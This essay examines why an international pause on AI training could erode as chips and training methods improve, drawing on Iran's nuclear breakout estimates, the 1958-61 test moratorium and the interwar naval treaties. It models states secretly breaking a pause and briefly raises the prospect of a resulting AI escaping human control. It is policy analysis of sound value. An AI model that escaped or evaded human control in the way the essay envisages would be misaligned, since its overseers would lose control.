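# Growing incentives to break an AI pause as overhang accumulates

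## The argument that an AI pause weakens with time

An AI pause is an agreed or imposed halt to training AI systems more capable than a stated limit. Drafters can set the limit as an amount of computation, which inspectors can estimate from the chips in use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs of more than 10²⁴ FLOP (computer arithmetic operations). Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times that much computation.

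An agreement that halts only training lets other progress continue. Chip makers keep making more and faster chips, investors still have money to spend, and researchers find methods that reach the same capability with less computation. The overhang is the resulting gap between the most capable system that someone could train with existing means and the most capable one that anyone has trained. Hardware overhang is the part that comes from more or better chips, and algorithmic overhang is the part from training methods that people know but do not use at scale.

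Defection means breaking the pause, secretly or openly, while others still keep it. (A country that pauses alone has a different problem, since the others have promised nothing and can catch up. Scher and colleagues guess that this would take the nearest Chinese company about six months if the United States paused alone.) The defection that matters most here is a breakout, a rapid move from permitted capability to one that gives a decisive advantage. The response window is the part of the breakout during which the other parties, if they discovered it, would still have time to respond effectively.

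Suppose two rival states sign a pause. Training the forbidden system would take 100 units of computation, and either state could hide a cluster of chips that performs 5 units a month, so a breakout would last 20 months. The other state needs 4 months to do anything useful in response, such as restarting its own programme, so it must discover the breakout within the first 16 months. This period is the response window. If the pause lasts until the same money buys chips twice as fast, a hidden cluster of the same price could complete the breakout in 10 months, and the window shrinks to 6. Another doubling shortens the breakout to 5 months and the window to 1. A training method that halves the computation needed has the same effect as doubling the speed of the chips, and the effects of the two kinds of progress multiply.

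The figures are arbitrary, but the pattern is general. The window shrinks faster than the breakout time because the other side still needs 4 months, however cheap chips become. Meanwhile, both states' best systems look the same as they did when the states signed the agreement.

### Four premises

The argument that such a pause weakens with time runs as follows.

1. The means of training keep improving during a pause.
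2. Better means make a breakout faster, or take it further in the same time.
3. A faster or larger breakout is more tempting.
4. Nothing that deters defection grows as quickly.

If all four hold, the pause becomes less stable the longer it lasts. How long it lasts also depends on its initial margin of stability, which may be wide enough to withstand ten years of erosion or so narrow that the pause fails in the first month for reasons unrelated to overhang. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that no pause would even start, because pausing is a "robustly dominated strategy" that no rational state would choose however dangerous it thought superintelligence to be. The argument from overhang assumes that a pause can start and that its members can have good reason to keep it for a while.

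Whether the means of training keep improving during a pause depends on what the agreement forbids. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on AI algorithms as well as training, and would keep every large group of chips under inspection. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* recommends a different course, Plan A. According to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the research organisation Forethought, Plan A halts software progress around 2030 while computing power keeps growing. Supporters of a strict pause respond to concerns about overhang by saying that a pause which leaves chips and algorithms unrestricted has already failed. They have a point, but a ban on research won't stop all of it. Even *AI breakout time*, a LessWrong post in favour of a pause with such a ban, expects that over a long enough period someone will do some of the research illicitly and publish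 it.

Faster chips almost certainly shorten a breakout if computation sets its pace, but they help less if the slow step is something else, such as collecting data or running physical experiments.

A faster breakout is more tempting only if the prize is worth winning. A commenter on *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* disputes that it is, arguing that if the resulting AI escapes human control, the defector loses along with everyone else and has no reason to cheat. But the same commenter expects the danger to fall as understanding improves, and a pause gives time for that improvement. The temptation could therefore grow even without any new chips, because a breakout that looks suicidal in the first year may look like a reasonable gamble in the tenth.

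The argument depends mostly on the claim that nothing that deters defection grows as quickly as overhang. If that claim is false, overhang could accumulate for decades without weakening the pause. Detection methods can improve too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) responds to the charge that AI agreements are unstable by arguing that verification can make it harder for a defector to build a large lead, which lowers the value of defecting first. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, derives a shrinking response window from a formal model, but holds the cost of monitoring fixed and acknowledges that cheaper monitoring could offset the effect.

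Forethought gives reasons to expect deterrence to weaken over time instead. Presidents change, and public support for a pause may wane. If the punishment is destroying data centres and factories, the side carrying it out gives up more as both sides build more. The premise is therefore a forecast about inspection technology and politics over many years, and it deserves little confidence, as such forecasts usually do.

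### From overhang to temptation

A state that considers a breakout has two prospects to compare. Let W be the value to it of a breakout that nobody answers in time, L the value if the others do answer, p the chance of such an answer, k the cost of trying, and C the value of going on with the pause. Breaking the pause pays when

(1 − p)W + pL − k > C.

Overhang can tip this inequality by raising W, by lowering p or by lowering k.

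A higher W increases the reward for defecting, because with more chips available, a defector can take its new system further, or run more copies of it, before anyone reacts. The extreme case is an intelligence explosion, which is very fast AI progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. Forethought thinks that under Plan A a single project could carry one out in secret, have superintelligence within a week and gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

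The chance of a timely response can fall even if the prize stays the same. Suppose the inspectors in the two-state example have a 5 per cent chance each month of finding a hidden cluster. Their chance of finding it in time is 56 per cent with a window of 16 months, 26 per cent with 6 months, and 5 per cent with 1 month. If W is 10, C is 5, L is 0 and k is 1, the left-hand side is 3.4 on the day of signing, when the window is 16 months, which is well below the value of the pause. After the first doubling of the chips cuts the window to 6 months, it rises to 6.4, and defection becomes the better choice.

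A fall in k makes each state a little readier to try, but the larger effect may be to increase the number of states that can. If two states each have an independent 1 per cent chance of defecting in a given year, the pause has a 98 per cent chance of surviving the year. With twenty such actors, the chance falls to 82 per cent. Forethought treats the number of capable actors separately from the speed of a breakout. In its account of Plan A, more and more companies and countries acquire the chips and methods needed for a dangerous breakout during the 2030s. Quicker inspection raises p but doesn't reduce the number of capable actors, and inspectors have more places to check as that number grows.

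C also changes. It includes the risk that the other side defects first, and as Forethought points out, anyone who fears a rival's breakout has a reason to pre-empt it. A government may therefore defect even if it doesn't much want the prize. Once each side knows the other is making this calculation, a small change in one side's estimate of p can be self-reinforcing.

### Defection and the jump on release

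People who worry about overhang often focus on what happens when a pause ends on schedule: everyone starts training again with years of unused chips and methods, and capability leaps. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) lists this among the ways a pause could backfire. He writes that the overhang could bring explosive advances that are riskier than steady progress would have been, and that the world would have missed its chance to get used to weaker systems. He also lists the danger that an international agreement creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by cheating whatever the others do, and drives development into covert programmes. Bostrom does not connect the two risks. The argument that a pause weakens with time links them, because the same stock of chips and methods that would make ending the pause dangerous also increases the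 gain from cheating while the pause lasts.

Either danger can occur without the other. A jump on release requires the pause to have held to the end. A pause with perfect inspection and no limit on chip production would be stable but would still end in a jump. Another pause, whose members plan to relax the limit in small steps, might avoid the jump but lose a member to a covert project in its fourth year. Gradual release is a remedy for the jump, and inspection is a remedy for defection. Bostrom adds, in brackets, a more extreme case that involves both dangers, in which the pause holds until dangerous models can run on consumer-grade hardware, and after that nobody can govern them. A breakout would then require only a good computer, so the number of possible defectors would be roughly the number of people who have one.

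Forethought expects a race after a broken deal to be much faster and more dangerous than a race with no prior deal. A government that believes this has a reason to hold back, because setting off the race would be a worse outcome, which lowers L in the inequality above. But L is weighted by p, and overhang lowers p too, so the deterrent is weakest for a government that expects to finish before anyone can respond.

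### From the debate of 2023 to the proposals of 2026

In 2023 the best-known proposal was a six-month halt to the largest training runs, too short for much overhang to build up. Critics mainly warned of a leap in capabilities afterwards. Those who considered a longer pause also expected that, as training grew cheaper, governments would need ever stricter enforcement to maintain it, while any country that broke it stood to become immensely rich. A commenter on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a December 2023 LessWrong post, predicted that the parties to such a pause would find ways around it until one superpower broke out, and that the others would then have to resume or perish.

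The argument gained force as the proposed pauses grew longer. Scher and colleagues envision a halt that might last decades. Plan A, released in July 2026, would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan calls for a deal between all major powers and a verified slowdown by the United States and China. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan provides for destroying the computing power built after the deal if the deal fails. Forethought replied that the accumulated chips and unused methods, which it calls "dry tinder", might still leave the pause unstable.

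*AI breakout time* followed in September with an idea from the nuclear deal with Iran. It proposes setting the permitted level low enough that a breakout would take at least two to three years, and lowering it again if algorithms improve. In Gan's model, from November, the time to respond runs out while the visible gap between two countries stays fixed.

By early October 2026, no binding international pause had come to light. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for one did not yet exist. Ahead of American-Chinese talks on AI in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, noted that neither of the companies involved in a recent letter on pacing AI development had formally paused. ChinaTalk, a newsletter, treats even a slowdown by the United States alone as a hypothetical. With no long-running AI pause to study, evidence on how one would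 hold up over time has to come from formal models and from treaties about other weapons.

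## Breakout time in nuclear and naval arms control

The term breakout comes from nuclear arms control, where breakout time usually means the time a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb. American officials have published estimates of Iran's breakout time since before the 2015 nuclear deal, so there is a record of how Iran behaved as that time rose to a year and then fell to a week. Two older pauses, one on nuclear tests and one on battleships, each ended when a party abandoned it after years of technological progress.

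### How analysts estimate breakout time

Weapons-grade uranium contains about 90 per cent of the isotope uranium-235, while natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent. Gas centrifuges raise the share by spinning a uranium gas at high speed. How long this takes depends on the stock of partly enriched uranium, the number and efficiency of the centrifuges, and the amount one weapon requires. Analysts usually assume a weapon needs 25 kilograms of uranium-235, a figure set by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Experienced nuclear states have managed with less, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), but a beginner might need more because some material goes to waste.

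Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. Turning F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste takes

P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f) units, where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, waste and feed. The 2015 deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges, which do roughly 0.9 units of work a year each, and keep about 203 kilograms of uranium at 3.67 per cent. Suppose Iran fed in that stock first and natural uranium afterwards, leaving 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in the final waste. One bomb's worth would take about 4,400 units, and the centrifuges could do about 4,550 a year, so the breakout would last just under 12 months.

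The result depends heavily on the starting stock. If the same centrifuges started with 49 kilograms of uranium at 60 per cent, they would have only about 60 units of work left, which would take five days, although a real breakout would also need time to rearrange the centrifuges. Most of the work comes early. The Arms Control Association estimates that reaching 20 per cent takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade. A stock of enriched uranium therefore represents work already done, and a country can build it up for years without making a weapon.

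Published estimates of Iran's breakout time differ because analysts disagree about how well newer centrifuges perform, how many would break, and how fast Iran could install more. Many estimates assume the worst case. The usual definition of breakout time also covers only the production of the fissile material, although a bomb needs a metal core, a detonation system and some means of delivery.

### The Iran deal

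The 2015 agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), does not explicitly require a one-year breakout time (Congressional Research Service, *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production*, 2022). American negotiators used breakout time to decide which limits to ask for. President Barack Obama told NPR (2015) that a year seemed long enough for other governments to respond if Iran expelled the inspectors and went for a bomb. US intelligence thought the remaining steps to a weapon would also take about a year, but Iran could work on them while it enriched uranium, so the total was still about a year.

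Estimates of the time needed to produce enough material for one bomb then changed as follows. The last two come from the current edition of the Congressional Research Service briefing *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

| Date | Estimated breakout time | Who gave the estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2015, before the deal | 2 to 3 months | President Obama, citing US intelligence | NPR |
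| January 2019, limits in force | about 12 months | US director of national intelligence | Arms Control Association |
| June 2020 | 3 to 6 months | range of analysts' estimates | Arms Control Association |
| March 2022 | as little as 1 week | State Department official | Congressional Research Service |
| May 2025 | probably less than 1 week | US Defense Intelligence Agency | Congressional Research Service |

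The United States announced its withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, and Iran kept to the limits for about another year. The United States was the first country to leave, and it left while Iran's breakout time was near its longest. The deal did not limit American weapons. Domestic politics in the United States and a dispute over what the deal should have covered explain the withdrawal much better than accumulated capacity does.

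Iran's behaviour afterwards is some evidence against the claim that a faster breakout is more tempting. It notified the IAEA before it exceeded the limits, and offered to return to them in exchange for sanctions relief. The Arms Control Association interpreted this as an attempt to pressure the other parties, not a dash for a bomb. In 2025, when Iran's breakout time was perhaps a few days, US intelligence judged that it was still not building a weapon. But inspectors were visiting almost daily, and American officials were confident that they would detect an attempt. Iran would also have risked war for only a single untested bomb. Because the gain from defecting was small and the chance of discovery was high, a shorter breakout time may not have mattered much.

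Iran's short breakout time may have mattered more to its opponents. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment plants. Five years earlier, the Arms Control Association had warned that treating breakout as the deadline for intervention could be used to justify a military strike. This suggests that a pause can also end in a pre-emptive attack by a side that fears the other's potential, though it doesn't prove that the short breakout time caused the bombing.

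The deal's schedule would have shortened the breakout time too. Limits on centrifuges and stocks were due to start expiring in January 2026. Obama told NPR that by years 13 to 15, advanced centrifuges could bring breakout times "almost down to zero". The State Department then claimed that he had been describing a world without a deal (The Times of Israel, *Washington walks back ‘near-zero’ Iran breakout time comment*, 2015). That is hard to reconcile with the transcript, in which he is answering a worry about the deal's expiry. Using Iran's unpublished plan for expanding enrichment, the Institute for Science and International Security (2016) independently estimated a longer breakout time of four months in year 13, down from the six months it had estimated a year earlier.

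Experience was harder to limit than equipment. *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy*, from the think tank CSIS, emphasises that the JCPOA restricted the testing and manufacture of advanced centrifuges as well as their use. Once Iran stopped observing those restrictions, it learned how to run better centrifuges. According to the Congressional Research Service, State Department officials later concluded that even a full return to the deal would give a breakout time of less than a year. Iran could have shipped out its uranium and taken its centrifuges apart, but its engineers would have kept their knowledge. This retained knowledge is the part of the Iranian record that most resembles algorithmic overhang.

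The June 2025 strikes lengthened the estimated time Iran would need to build a bomb, but they also left inspectors unable to see what the programme was doing. The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme, sources say* (2026) reports that American intelligence put the time to a finished weapon at three to six months before the strikes and nine months to a year afterwards, and that the war that began in February 2026 did not change the estimate. These figures cover the whole bomb, so they are not comparable with the one week for material alone. A nine-month breakout that nobody notices for eight months leaves less time to respond than a three-month breakout that inspectors notice in the first week.

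As of November 2026, the IAEA could not verify the location of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or rule out that Iran had diverted some of it (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, 2026). It also did not know where one enrichment plant was. Iran had declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and the bombing began the next day, when inspectors were due to visit (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). On 19 November, Britain, France, Germany and the United States were still pressing Iran to let inspectors into the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran had reaffirmed in a June memorandum with the United States that it would not develop nuclear weapons, and officials of both countries said Iran had not resumed enrichment.

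Even the original one-year figure covered only part of the danger. The Congressional Research Service notes that it assumed Iran would use its declared plants, whereas the US government thought Iran more likely to use a secret one. Neither the US government nor the IAEA has publicly described evidence of secret production.

### Schelling on head starts

The American economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Stability of Total Disarmament* (1961) that disarmament is stable only if a head start in rearming is not decisive. Superpowers that gave up all their weapons would still know how to make them, so a serious crisis could start a race to rearm. If the first state to finish could use a few weapons to destroy its rival's factories, each would have a reason to start at the first suspicion that the other was rearming. Neither would need to hurry if the slower state could still complete its own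 weapons.

Schelling was extending the view of Cold War strategists that the superpowers would be less likely to fight if each protected its weapons for use in retaliation. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson 2019) ranks this notion of stability among the most important in nuclear strategy. In a disarmed world, each side would instead need to protect its ability to rearm. Schelling's later book *Arms and Influence*, excerpted on the blog Isegoria, describes the worst confrontation as one in which each side expects to win by moving first and to lose by being slow. Technology can also favour waiting. Schelling observed that if countries relied on shore batteries and submarines for defence, even an aggressor would want to provoke the other side into attacking.

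A head start in rearming is decisive if the leader can disable its rival before the rival catches up. Suppose two disarmed states each need 12 months to rearm. One begins in secret, and the other finds out 3 months later and begins too. The first state is then the only armed power for 3 months. If technology improves until each can rearm in 2 months, the first state still has 3 months alone, because its rival also rearms faster. But the rival now finds out after the first state has finished, too late to stop it from rearming, and better weapons may let the first state do more damage in those 3 months.

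*Strategy and Arms Control*, which Schelling wrote with Morton Halperin the same year, adds that deeper cuts require better inspection. Twenty hidden missiles matter little if both sides openly keep hundreds, but they could decide a war if both sides are supposed to have none. Schelling and Halperin judged an agreement by its effect on the incentives to start a war, and thought some agreements might sensibly let certain forces grow.

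Stability in Schelling's sense means that a broken agreement doesn't lead to war. The agreement may still be easy to break, as the test moratorium was.

### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958, when talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva. They had no signed agreement and no inspection system. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing, although he promised to give notice first. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

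Weapons research continued while testing was paused. Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, ran experiments that released only tiny amounts of nuclear energy, and designers on both sides had ideas that they could not try at full scale. These untested designs were a kind of overhang. According to the Soviet bomb designer Andrei Sakharov, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists on 10 July 1961 that tests would resume. Sakharov objected that this would mainly help the Americans. The first test took place on 1 September, and more than 50 followed in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, at about 50 megatons. The Soviet Union probably could not have carried out so many tests so quickly unless its laboratories had already done much of the work.

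The United States was ready to resume testing underground but not in the atmosphere. It carried out an underground test on 15 September, ten days after President Kennedy ordered a resumption. Atmospheric tests needed ships, aircraft and bases in the Pacific, and did not start until 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet ones. Kennedy said in March 1962 that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. He also rejected the idea of simply staying prepared to test during a moratorium, arguing that a free society could not keep its best scientists waiting for a test that might never happen.

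Politics seems to have determined when the moratorium broke. Khrushchev told his scientists of the decision five weeks after a tense summit with Kennedy in Vienna, during the Berlin crisis, and Moscow cited both Western policy on Germany and the French tests. Untested designs had accumulated in both countries, but only the Soviet Union broke the moratorium. The backlog did make resumption more rewarding, since a long series of tests would yield far more than a single test. It also gave the Soviet Union months of atmospheric testing before the United States could respond in kind. That lead was not decisive because the United States already had a huge arsenal, which may be why breaking the moratorium caused alarm but no war.

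The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which followed, was narrower and has lasted much longer. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support conditional on four safeguards: an active programme of underground tests, well-supported weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and better detection of violations. Kennedy accepted them. Underground testing also partly solved the problem he had described in 1962, because it gave the scientists real work. None of the three original parties has gone back to atmospheric testing. The safeguards may have helped, but so did the permission to test underground, which left much less to gain from breaking the treaty.

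### The naval treaties

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the size of their fleets and, with some exceptions, to build no new battleships for ten years. The treaty allowed Britain and the United States about five tons of battleships each for every three it allowed Japan. A treaty signed in London in 1930 extended the halt to the end of 1936 and limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the three largest navies.

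The navies used the time in different ways. American designers improved the performance of ships within the weight limits, while Italy understated the weight of some of its ships. Japan built support ships that its yards could later turn into aircraft carriers, and cruisers that could take heavier guns once the limits ended. Aircraft improved everywhere. The United States stayed well below its permitted tonnage until 1934, when Congress authorised building up to the limits.

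Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty at the end of 1936. It wanted naval equality with Britain and the United States, and officers who resented the treaty's ratio had gained influence in its navy. Japan had also occupied Manchuria in 1931 and announced in 1933 that it was leaving the League of Nations. These causes were mostly political, but new designs also made leaving more attractive, notably a plan for battleships of more than 60,000 tons, when the treaty allowed 35,000. If unused capacity had been the main reason to leave, the United States should have left first, because it had by far the most.

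American capacity had been one reason Japan signed. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led its delegation in 1922, believed Japan could not win a building race against a much richer country, and that a ratio at least restrained the Americans too. Overhang can therefore make a pause more attractive to a party that expects to lose if the race resumes. This effect lasts only while that party's leaders keep reasoning this way, and by 1934 the Japanese navy's leaders gave more weight to equality.

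Japan's head start also took years to produce results. It began building the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937 and put it into service in December 1941. By then the United States had passed two large naval expansion acts, the second of which, in July 1940, authorised about 70 per cent more tonnage. Those ships would take years to arrive, which gave Japan's leaders a reason to go to war before the ships were ready. The American ability to outbuild Japan did not deter the attack on Pearl Harbor, though it helped decide the war.

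### The search for overhang in other technologies

In December 2023, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for technologies that had leapt ahead after an interruption and caught up with their earlier trend, and found that such overhang was uncommon. Land speed records showed it in part, but the gains did not last, and few people had ever put much effort into breaking those records. The survey is evidence about what happens once an interruption ends, but if interruptions rarely build up useful capacity, there is also less to gain from breaking one early.

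Readers proposed the interwar navies as a counterexample. The survey's author found figures for the total tonnage of many navies from 1865 to 2011, which seemed to show overhang for the United States and possibly Italy, but for no other great power. A specialist in naval history persuaded him not to trust the figures. They mixed warships with auxiliary ships and active ships with reserves, and in places seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. No available dataset appeared accurate even to within a factor of two. The author also doubted that good data would settle the question, since the size of a rich country's navy depends mostly on how threatened the country feels.

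One reader replied that only aircraft carriers mattered. Counting a small escort carrier as 0.3 of a full-sized one, he calculated that the American carrier fleet had grown about eightfold by 1945, and he attributed this to years of improvement in aircraft while few ships were being built. The naval specialist disagreed about the cause, arguing that the United States was at war and would have built many ships with or without the treaties. The specialist's explanation is stronger, because the war began several years after the limits ended and is enough to explain the building.

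Another reader, commenting on the AI Impacts blog, questioned how relevant such cases are to AI. Most technologies depend on research into the technology itself, so little else accumulates when that research stops. AI may depend more on computing power, which keeps getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses training. This objection makes the survey considerably less reassuring. The survey is better evidence against a general law of overhang than against overhang in AI.

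### What carries over to AI

Parts of the nuclear method apply easily to AI. The most capable permitted AI system corresponds to the uranium stock, chips to the centrifuges, and the computation still needed for a dangerous system to the remaining separative work. One proposal, *AI breakout time*, would set the limits of a pause this way. An estimate based on declared compute would share the nuclear method's weaknesses. It would miss a covert project, just as the Iranian estimate left out secret plants, and it would measure a state's capability but not its intentions.

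The resources needed for a breakout are much less certain for AI than for nuclear weapons. Physicists know roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, and they can calculate the separative work to produce it from a formula that no research will change. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous AI system would take, and better training methods keep lowering the amount. An estimate for AI breakout could be wrong by a large factor when an agreement is signed and become less accurate every year.

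AI can also speed its own development. AI systems already help researchers build their successors, whereas enriched uranium reduces the work that remains but does not help anyone design a better centrifuge. If a hidden cluster needs 20 months at constant speed, as in the earlier two-state example, inspectors who discover it when 60 per cent of the work is done have 8 months left. If the project instead starts at that speed and becomes 50 per cent faster each time it completes a fifth of the work, it takes a little over 10 months, and discovery at the same point leaves about 2. Inspectors who extrapolated from the early months would greatly overestimate the time they had left.

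AI may differ even more from these cases in what a state could gain by breaking out. One bomb would not have let Iran disarm its enemies, the Soviet test series did not overturn the nuclear balance, and *Yamato* did not win the Pacific war. If an AI breakout led to an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few weeks could be decisive in Schelling's sense, and Iran's restraint at a breakout time of one week would be a poor guide to how a state would behave under an AI pause. If AI progress stayed gradual enough for rivals to catch up, the historical cases would be more relevant, and in those cases political disputes did more than stored-up capacity to break the agreements.

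## What builds up during a pause and how it shortens a breakout

Besides chips and known training methods, a pause can build up methods that researchers have published but nobody is allowed to use. Which of the three grow depends on the kind of pause.

### What each kind of pause lets grow

A cap on the size of training runs does not by itself slow the growth in chips, because companies still need them to run existing models for customers. Factories could keep making chips even under the inspections that Scher and colleagues propose. Plan A relies on chips for most of its progress, because capability gained from more computation is probably safer than capability gained from new methods. For example, a very large model can reason in readable text, while a smaller one built with new methods might not. Forethought quotes figures from the AI Futures Project in which the world's computing power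 would grow by a factor of about 5 a year from 2030 to 2033, and by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year from 2034 to 2040.

Governments could also shrink the stock of chips. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A proposed destroying many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip the factories. The commenter guessed that rebuilding them and training leading systems again would take 10 to 20 years. The surviving chips would also wear out, perhaps after about five years of use.

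Training methods are ideas, so they are harder to freeze. The research ban that Scher and colleagues propose would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to catch violations. Plan A keeps research legal but requires companies to publish it, and an international consortium decides which methods they may use. The commenter who wanted to destroy the factories doubted that regulators could do this well, and imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about making its model smoother to use. The model also becomes slightly more intelligent, rivals copy the technique, and months pass before any regulator persuades a head of government to object. The commenter guessed that such oversight could at most halve the pace of progress. If efficiency normally triples each year, progress at half that pace would still multiply it by 243 in a decade.

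The third stock is knowledge of banned methods, which Plan A's publication rule creates. Forethought points out that a defector could gain a large advantage almost at once by using every banned method. It would need no research programme of its own, and it could see from the list of bans which methods the regulators feared most. Secrecy would not remove this stock. One participant in the discussion noted that if American and Chinese officials oversaw each other's laboratories and kept the results secret, both governments would still know the dangerous methods, and they are the parties best able to run a covert project.

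| Kind of pause | Installed chips | Known training methods | Published but banned methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training runs alone | grow | grow | none |
| Cap, inspected chips and a research ban (Scher and colleagues) | grow under inspection | grow slowly, through illicit research | few |
| Plan A | grow fast | grow, but more slowly than now | grow |
| Ban on new chips, with slow software progress | frozen | grow, and companies use them as they go | few |
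| Dismantled chip supply | shrink | grow unless governments restrict research | none unless governments restrict research |

### How fast training methods improve

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by estimating how much less computation developers need each year to reach a fixed level of performance. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed had halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of nearly 3x a year, with a range from 1.8x to 5.3x. They measured how well models predict text, so their estimate leaves out improvements in the later stages of training, where models learn to follow instructions and to reason.

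Estimates that include newer models are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a study involving the research organisation Epoch AI, puts many tests on a single scale and estimates a gain of about 6x a year. Aaron Scher, the first author of the treaty proposal, reached a much higher figure in a LessWrong post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several capability levels, he measured how quickly the least computation used to reach it fell among models released between 2023 and 2025. The median reduction was 16x per year, and an average weighted by his own judgement was 60x. Scher warned that the analysis was quick and might contain major mistakes.

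His figures describe catch-up progress, or reaching a level that someone else has already reached. Developers who are catching up know that the goal is achievable, and they can train their models on the output of better ones. A defector trying to exceed a pause's limit would have no better model to copy, so the 3x and 6x estimates are more relevant to a breakout. The catch-up rate matters more for how quickly additional countries could reach the limit, and for the trailing state that defects in Gan's model.

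### Whether better methods need large experiments

If researchers could find better methods only by training very large models, a cap on training would also stop most algorithmic progress. One commenter on Plan A asserted that about 90 per cent of such progress depends on scale. The best evidence for a claim like this is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who tried to account for an estimated 22,000x gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from small models and measured how much efficiency was lost. These innovations, together with others described in the literature, accounted for a gain of less than 100x.

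Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design at several sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. Allowing for this, they could account for a gain of 6,930x, most of it from the switch to the transformer. Progress for small models had therefore been much slower than the usual estimates suggest. A small hidden cluster may gain much less than 3x a year from new methods, while a state that seizes a large legal cluster could get the full benefit.

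But discovering a method whose benefits appear at large scale may not require a large experiment. The Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 trained their largest version in three and a half days on eight chips, using about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would let anyone run training of up to 10²² FLOP without approval, which is over 400 times as much. Their training limits would not have prevented that discovery, though their ban on research might have.

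Other discoveries needed far more computation. In 2022 DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. To establish this, it trained more than 400 models, some with over 16 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). A pause would hinder this kind of work much more than a search for new designs. A cap would probably slow algorithmic progress without stopping it, but nobody has measured by how much. A pause might also permit AI systems that are good at research, and their work could make up for some of the progress lost by banning large experiments.

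### The combined gap

Because gains in hardware and methods multiply, analysts combine them into effective compute, a measure that Tom Davidson used in an earlier report on AI progress for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. If computing power grows by a factor c each year and efficiency by a factor a, then after t years the effective compute available for training has grown by

(c × a)ᵗ.

If nobody uses the increase for training, the gap widens by the same factor. If computing power grows 4x a year and efficiency 3x, the gap widens by 12² = 144x in two years. If the chip stock is frozen, it widens by 3² = 9x, and if methods are frozen instead, by 4² = 16x. If both are frozen, it does not widen. Even over two years, the result varies greatly across the range of efficiency estimates.

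| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gap after two years, computing power growing 4x a year | Gap after two years, chip stock frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8x (low end of the 2024 estimate) | 52x | 3x |
| 3x | 144x | 9x |
| 6x | 576x | 36x |
| 16x (catch-up only) | 4,096x | 256x |
| 60x (catch-up only) | 57,600x | 3,600x |

The danger of a 144x gap depends on how much more effective compute a dangerous system needs. In his Open Philanthropy report, Davidson estimated how much more effective compute it would take to get from AI that can readily perform 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to artificial general intelligence, which could perform all of them. His best guess was 10,000x, but he thought anything from about 10x to 100,000,000x was plausible.

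Suppose a pause began when AI could do the 20 per cent. If effective compute grew 12x a year, it would grow 10,000x in 3.7 years, after which a defector could train the general system. With the chip stock frozen, growth would be 3x a year and this would take 8.4 years. If the general system needs only 10x more effective compute, the times are 11 months and 2.1 years, and if it needs 100,000,000x more, they are 7.4 and 16.8 years. Freezing the chip stock more than doubles the time in every case, but uncertainty about how much compute is needed changes the result even more.

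Under Plan A, the gap would grow more slowly than the chip stock, because companies would use some of the new chips to train permitted systems. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a capability ceiling that rises in the early 2030s and stops in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts. But a defector could use all the chips it controls, including those that had been serving customers, to go beyond the ceiling, so the speed of a breakout depends on the whole stock.

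### From more chips to a faster explosion

Davidson, now at Forethought, estimated that speed in July 2026. He considered an intelligence explosion that would last one year if it began around 2030. Under Plan A, computing power would grow about 100x by the start of 2033 and another 100x by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes the explosion s times faster, its length after n tenfold increases is

one year ÷ sⁿ.

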